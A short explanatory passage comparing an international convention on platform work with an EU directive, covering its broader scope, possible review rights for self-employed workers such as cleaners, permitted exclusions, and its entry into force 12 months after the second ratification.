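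The convention is broader than the directive in a few respects. It covers platforms that merely "facilitate" work, so it may reach websites that do not organise the work. It also has no general exception for business users. A self-employed cleaner who cannot use Article 11 of the directive might therefore get a right to a review if her country ratified the convention. However, governments may take her employment status into account and may exclude limited categories of workers where special problems arise.

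The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It enters into force 12 months after the second ratification, so even if two governments ratified it in December 2026, it would not bind them until December 2027.
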